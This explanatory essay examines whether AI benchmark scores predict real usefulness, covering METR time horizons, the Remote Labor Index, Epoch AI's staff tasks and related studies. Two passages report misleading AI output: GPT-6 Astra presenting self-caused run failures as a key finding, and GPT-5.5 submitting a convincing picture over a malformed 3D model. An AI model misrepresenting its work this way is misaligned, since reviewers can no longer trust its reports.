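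A model with a one-hour horizon, which succeeds at one-hour tasks about half the time, is closer to one that reliably completes half of those tasks than to one that has an even chance of completing each. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by a model at the same task were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, with the chance of success that METR's kind of formula predicts, about 60% would be.

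Timothy Lee lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). He adds that GPT-2 could do only two-second tasks, so one could call GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder". Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis gives a reason to distrust such ratios. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks get barely harder for models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they used.

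Their method estimates each model's ability separately from its horizon. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore mainly measure how well models do on this set of tasks, with hours as an approximate label.

The estimates in hours are least certain at the high end of the scale. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks, which left few to set an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

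The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be affected if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. The available data can't show whether it did.

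### Can hours measure exam questions?

METR's suite contains both short questions and long projects. According to Lee, the easiest tasks include factual questions about programming language syntax, and the hardest take a person about 30 hours. This makes the suite the closest thing to a single scale for question answering and extended work. But nearly all its tasks are related to software. The quick tasks tend to be questions, while the slow ones need many steps and tools, so the time horizon can't separate the effects of how long a task takes a person, how many steps it has and whether it needs tools either.

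Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 study in which METR applied its method to other sets of tasks. On questions about videos, human time had little correlation with the models' success, and METR concluded that the time horizon wasn't a sound measure there. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time predicted success poorly across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

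MMLU would probably also fit poorly on a scale based on how long questions take people. Most of its questions take a person who knows the answer a minute or less, so differences in time explain little about why some are harder. A factual question is usually hard because few people know the answer. A specialist in bird anatomy could say at once how many tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, while someone else might spend a day in a library. Neither time measures how hard the question is for a model trained on the relevant paper.

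Another problem is that guessing raises MMLU scores. With four options, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%. Its "50% horizon" would therefore be the question length at which it could answer only a third of the questions without seeing the options. In METR's formula, the chance of success also falls towards zero as tasks get longer, while on MMLU it should level off at about 25%.

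### The November 2026 update

METR extended its measure in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier chart had shown the length of tasks that models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate for 2019 to 2025. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

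Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR would probably struggle to express these results in hours, because a person might spend a week designing either a good evaluation or a useless one, depending on the quality of the idea. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, the fast doubling describes work that a program can check, and the judgement tasks are not on that scale.

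Some commentators convert ECI scores into hours, which would put MMLU and long projects on one scale. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' internal tasks are different from those in METR's original suite, and messier, so an hour of human work on one set isn't equivalent to an hour on the other.

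### Do exam scores and agent scores rise together?

Putting scores from the two kinds of test on one scale assumes that models which do better on one kind usually do better on the other. A high correlation between the scores may not show this, because any two scores that rise steadily with a common cause will be highly correlated. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did better on MMLU, the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the customer service test Tau-Bench Retail as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. Its MMLU scores have a correlation of 0.98 with its scores on each of the other two tests. These figures come from three settings of one model, so they show only that more effort helped on all three tests.

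Model size and release date work in much the same way as the effort setting. Suppose that a model's exam score is g + u and its agent score is g + v, where g is an ability that both tests need, and u and v are unrelated strengths that matter on only one of them. If u and v each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is:

r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + 1)

Models ranging from the tiny ones of 2022 to the best of 2026 vary widely in general ability. If Var(g) is 9 for such a collection, the correlation is 0.90. Among the five leading models of one season, Var(g) might be 0.25, and the correlation would be 0.20. The exam therefore predicts agent performance very well in the first group and poorly in the second, even though both tests are the same. The correlation of 0.965 between STEM and other subjects on MMLU came from a similarly wide collection.

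One remedy is to compare only models of similar size and release date. Another is to subtract the part of each score that size and release date predict, then correlate what remains. The second method can remove too much. Larger models may do better on both tests because they have more of some ability that both tests need, and subtracting the effect of size also removes those differences in ability from the scores.

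In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from ability without discarding either. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists often study it with factor models, which explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities and an error specific to each test. Kearns applied a factor model to a public leaderboard's results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. One factor dominated, and it appeared to be a proxy for the language models' size.

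Computer scientists often use a different approach, based on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. Kearns argues that this approach neglects measurement error, so the abilities it finds fit the particular benchmarks too closely. The thesis's alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses size to help predict a model's abilities, then predicts its scores from those abilities while allowing for measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model, after adjusting for the number of parameters. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

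The problem sets in this study mostly have short answers, so the study can't settle whether exam ability and agent ability are distinct. But it does weaken a common argument for treating them as one, because a strong general factor across many benchmarks may mainly reflect the mix of large and small models in the sample.

The two kinds of test can rank today's leading models differently. On HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 80.2% to 72.2%. On the professional tasks of GDPx, Astra leads by 19.3% to 16.4%. In log-odds, Fable's lead is 0.44 and Astra's is 0.20. Refusals and luck may explain some of the reversal on GDPx, and scores from only two models are not enough to establish a correlation of any size.

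### When an index changes its components

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives each of its tests a fixed weight and adds up the results, without estimating difficulties or hidden abilities. The current version leaves out MMLU-Pro and gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10%.

Removing a saturated test changes the totals more than the ranking. If the leading models all score between 88% and 91% on a test with a weight of 10%, the test adds about 9 points to each model's total but at most 0.3 points to the difference between any two models. Without it, the index separates strong models better, and their totals fall if the replacement is harder.

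Suppose Artificial Analysis replaced HLE-Diamond with GDPx at the same 10% weight. Fable 5.2 scores 80.2 on HLE-Diamond and 16.4 on GDPx, so its overall score would fall by 10% of the difference, or 6.4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's would fall by 5.3 points. Both models would appear to have become worse, and Fable would lose 1.1 points relative to Astra, even though neither model's abilities had changed.

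When a new, harder benchmark is added, ECI estimates its difficulty from the results of the models that have taken it, so low scores on it don't automatically lower a model's estimated capability. A change in the mix of benchmarks can still favour some models, as the separate scores for mathematics and software engineering show. For a weighted average like the Artificial Analysis index, however, a chart spanning two versions is meaningful only if someone has tested the older models on the new components and recalculated their totals.

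## Do the scores predict usefulness outside the test?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A firm that wants to give work to a model also needs predictive validity, meaning that scores correlate with some outcome outside the test, such as how often clients accept the model's work. A test can have either property without the other. A perfect test of arithmetic wouldn't help a firm choose between two bookkeeping models that both add correctly but sometimes add the wrong figures. A model's release date doesn't measure any ability, but it predicts usefulness fairly well because newer models are usually better.

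Researchers can look for problems with construct validity by examining a test's questions, answer format and grading. They need results from actual work to check whether its scores predict usefulness outside the test, and those results are much scarcer.

### How benchmark papers justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used GPT-4o mini to screen out unsuitable papers, such as those that measured only speed or energy use. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and rejected 77.

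Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

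Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A score of 80% on a 300-question benchmark has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so without such estimates a reader may not be able to tell whether a small lead is due to luck.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability precisely and keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of the task, explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse, and check for contamination. They should compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and justify their claims about what the benchmark measures.

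When an exam written for people is reused to test models, the choice of items limits what the score can predict. Contestants in the AIME mathematics competition can't use calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A model's score on those problems doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

Bean and colleagues also tried their checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its designers present as a test of informal reasoning. A model can fail one of these problems because it misreads the question, reasons badly or makes an arithmetic mistake. The grader could remove the arithmetic by accepting an expression and calculating the result. Bean and colleagues would also reword some questions and keep others secret, because models score much lower on new problems of the same kind. They judge GSM8K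 generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly so as a test of logical reasoning.

The percentages in the review are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review ends with 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it covers neither GDPval nor GDPx. None of its eight recommendations requires comparing scores with results from real use, so a designer could follow them all without finding out whether models with higher scores produce more usable work.

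### Epoch AI's own staff tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

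A model that meets 65% of the criteria may save less than 65% of the labour, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, so a reviewer would have had to check the settings too.

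The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable version on the first try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step in its daily work, which is good evidence that people do use a model once it reliably meets the full standard. Dropping the task also makes the headline result less surprising, because a test that drops tasks once models can do them will consist of tasks they fail. The five remaining categories averaged 65%, and adding the chart task as a sixth with a full score would have raised the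 average to 71%.

Newer models haven't changed this conclusion so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for employees. But Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and a firm with more routine work might find more tasks like the basic chart.

### Paid freelance projects

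The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good.

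*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models in mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives three more results, which Anthropic published in November with the release of Claude Fable 5.2. The last column is calculated from the rates.

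| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are about one project apart, so their order means little. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is far too large to be luck on 240 projects.

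Part of the rise came from better test conditions rather than better models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent and added a tool for clicking through graphical programs. Each model could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. The Center found that this review improved results but didn't report by how much.

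The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while the average project was worth $580. Someone would still have had to separate the good work from the bad.

The projects are also a selected sample of freelance work, and Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will eliminate. Freelancers receive a brief with the files they need and finish when they deliver the work, while employees also have to find out what needs doing and deal with colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that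 a model could take over a whole profession.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their models at work more directly, because their own researchers delegate tasks to the models every day. OpenAI published data on this in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

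That average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

Naam compared time horizons converted from ECI scores with the companies' internal ones. For similar models at an 80% success rate, the converted horizon was 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, whose internal figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios are much larger when the converted horizon is that of the leading model of the time. Naam put that horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

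The 12-minute horizon is for an 80% success rate, so it can be consistent with the finding that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. If success falls from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, assuming both figures describe similar agents and tasks. The gap between benchmarks and internal work may therefore look quite different at a 50% success rate from the gap Naam reports at 80%.

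Naam also lists three objections from critics: ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If 10% of the tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to complete about 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible at every length, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

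An hour in METR's benchmark may also not equal an hour in the companies' estimates. METR based its original horizons on the times of skilled people who knew the field but not the particular project (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). A researcher who has worked on the same code for a year might finish in one hour what would take such a person four. If the companies estimate times for their own staff, part of the gap comes from this difference in familiarity. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark hours don't carry over directly to a company's daily work, but weak evidence that the true gap is 33-fold or 133-fold.

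Long tasks often needed human help even when they succeeded. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that took agents four to eight hours. These hours measure agents' time, so they can't be combined with the human hours in the other figures.

Agents that need help can still be useful. According to Fortune, several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. In mid-August, researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. More computing power could have contributed to that increase, but the end of the office hours is harder to explain unless the agents are useful.

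The Remote Labor Index adds to the evidence that, outside programming, how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Success rates didn't fall as human working time rose, and if anything they rose slightly. Models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

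### When members of the public use the model

In all these cases, people with some experience of the work set the task or judged the result. Models may be less useful to people who don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

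When given the scenarios directly, the models on average identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, both no better than the control group.

A model working alone receives the whole case in writing, whereas a participant has to decide which symptoms to mention and then which of the model's suggestions to believe. Information can get lost at either point, even if the model has all the medical knowledge it needs. The trial separates the two kinds of validity unusually well, because the models' results when working alone were good evidence of knowledge but poorly predicted how much they would help participants.

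Bean, Payne and colleagues found that neither standard medical question sets nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models date from 2024, and a current model might ask better follow-up questions, so the 34.5% may not apply to it. A developer would need another trial with people to find out, because testing a newer model alone on the same ten cases would again leave out the conversation.

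### The case for exam scores

Question-answering benchmarks are cheaper and easier to run than these studies. A simple program can grade MMLU. A laboratory can run this kind of exam on every version of a model during training and see within hours whether a change has damaged it. Running all 240 freelance projects at Fable 5's budget could cost up to $36,000, excluding human evaluation. Epoch AI's staff tasks are even harder for an outsider to repeat because the standard is what one organisation expects of its employees.

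Exam scores rank models well when their abilities differ widely. A buyer who knew only the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have chosen the more useful model for almost any office work. A test that both models fail completely can't distinguish between them. Exam scores are less help in choosing among leading models released around the same time.

Low scores on new work-based tests can mislead too, because they go out of date quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, and the best score on GDPx rose by more than half within a month. Someone who decided in late 2025 that agents couldn't do freelance projects would now be wrong about roughly 90 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

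High scores on work-based tests haven't translated directly into economic effects. GPT-5.2 had reached parity with professionals on GDPval by early 2026, but Epoch AI noted that AI's effect on the economy was still muted, and concluded that the benchmark didn't fully reflect real work. This is plausible because GDPval's requests are so well specified. But firms also need time to buy a model, connect it to their files and change their routines, so economic change would probably be slow at first even if the test predicted usable work perfectly.

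### Predicting rank and predicting usable work

A score can rank models correctly and still badly misrepresent how much of their work is usable. The Center for AI Safety found this when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as human evaluators had, then applied it to two models that weren't used to set the threshold.

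| Models | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. A firm that used the judge to choose between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would have picked the better one. But it would have expected about 19 of every 100 Opus 4.8 projects to be usable, while human evaluators accepted 8.

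In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made the picture with an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and current agents are still weak at operating such software. As AI models get better at producing convincing pictures and summaries, a judge that checks only those may overestimate them more.

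ECI also seems better at predicting rank than usability. Jaeho Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart near the top of that index. They tied for first place on Epoch AI's staff tasks. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but their high index scores were at least consistent with their rank on the tasks. The scores did not show that Epoch AI would have to reject or revise everything the two models produced.

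For a firm, the acceptance rate matters because checking takes time. If M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time a professional would need alone, and w the share of work that is good enough, OpenAI's formula for GDPval implies that using the model saves time only if

w > (M + R) / H

With GPT-5's averages on GDPval, the right-hand side is (4.5 + 109) / 404, or about 28%. If freelance projects took the same share of time to review, Claude Fable 5 would have slowed its users down in mid-2026, when it led the Remote Labor Index with 15.8%. Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would save time, but the second-placed Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, would not. The actual threshold depends on the work. A firm that can check a web application in ten minutes could benefit from a model with a much lower acceptance rate, while one that has to inspect every joint in a 3D model might need a higher rate.
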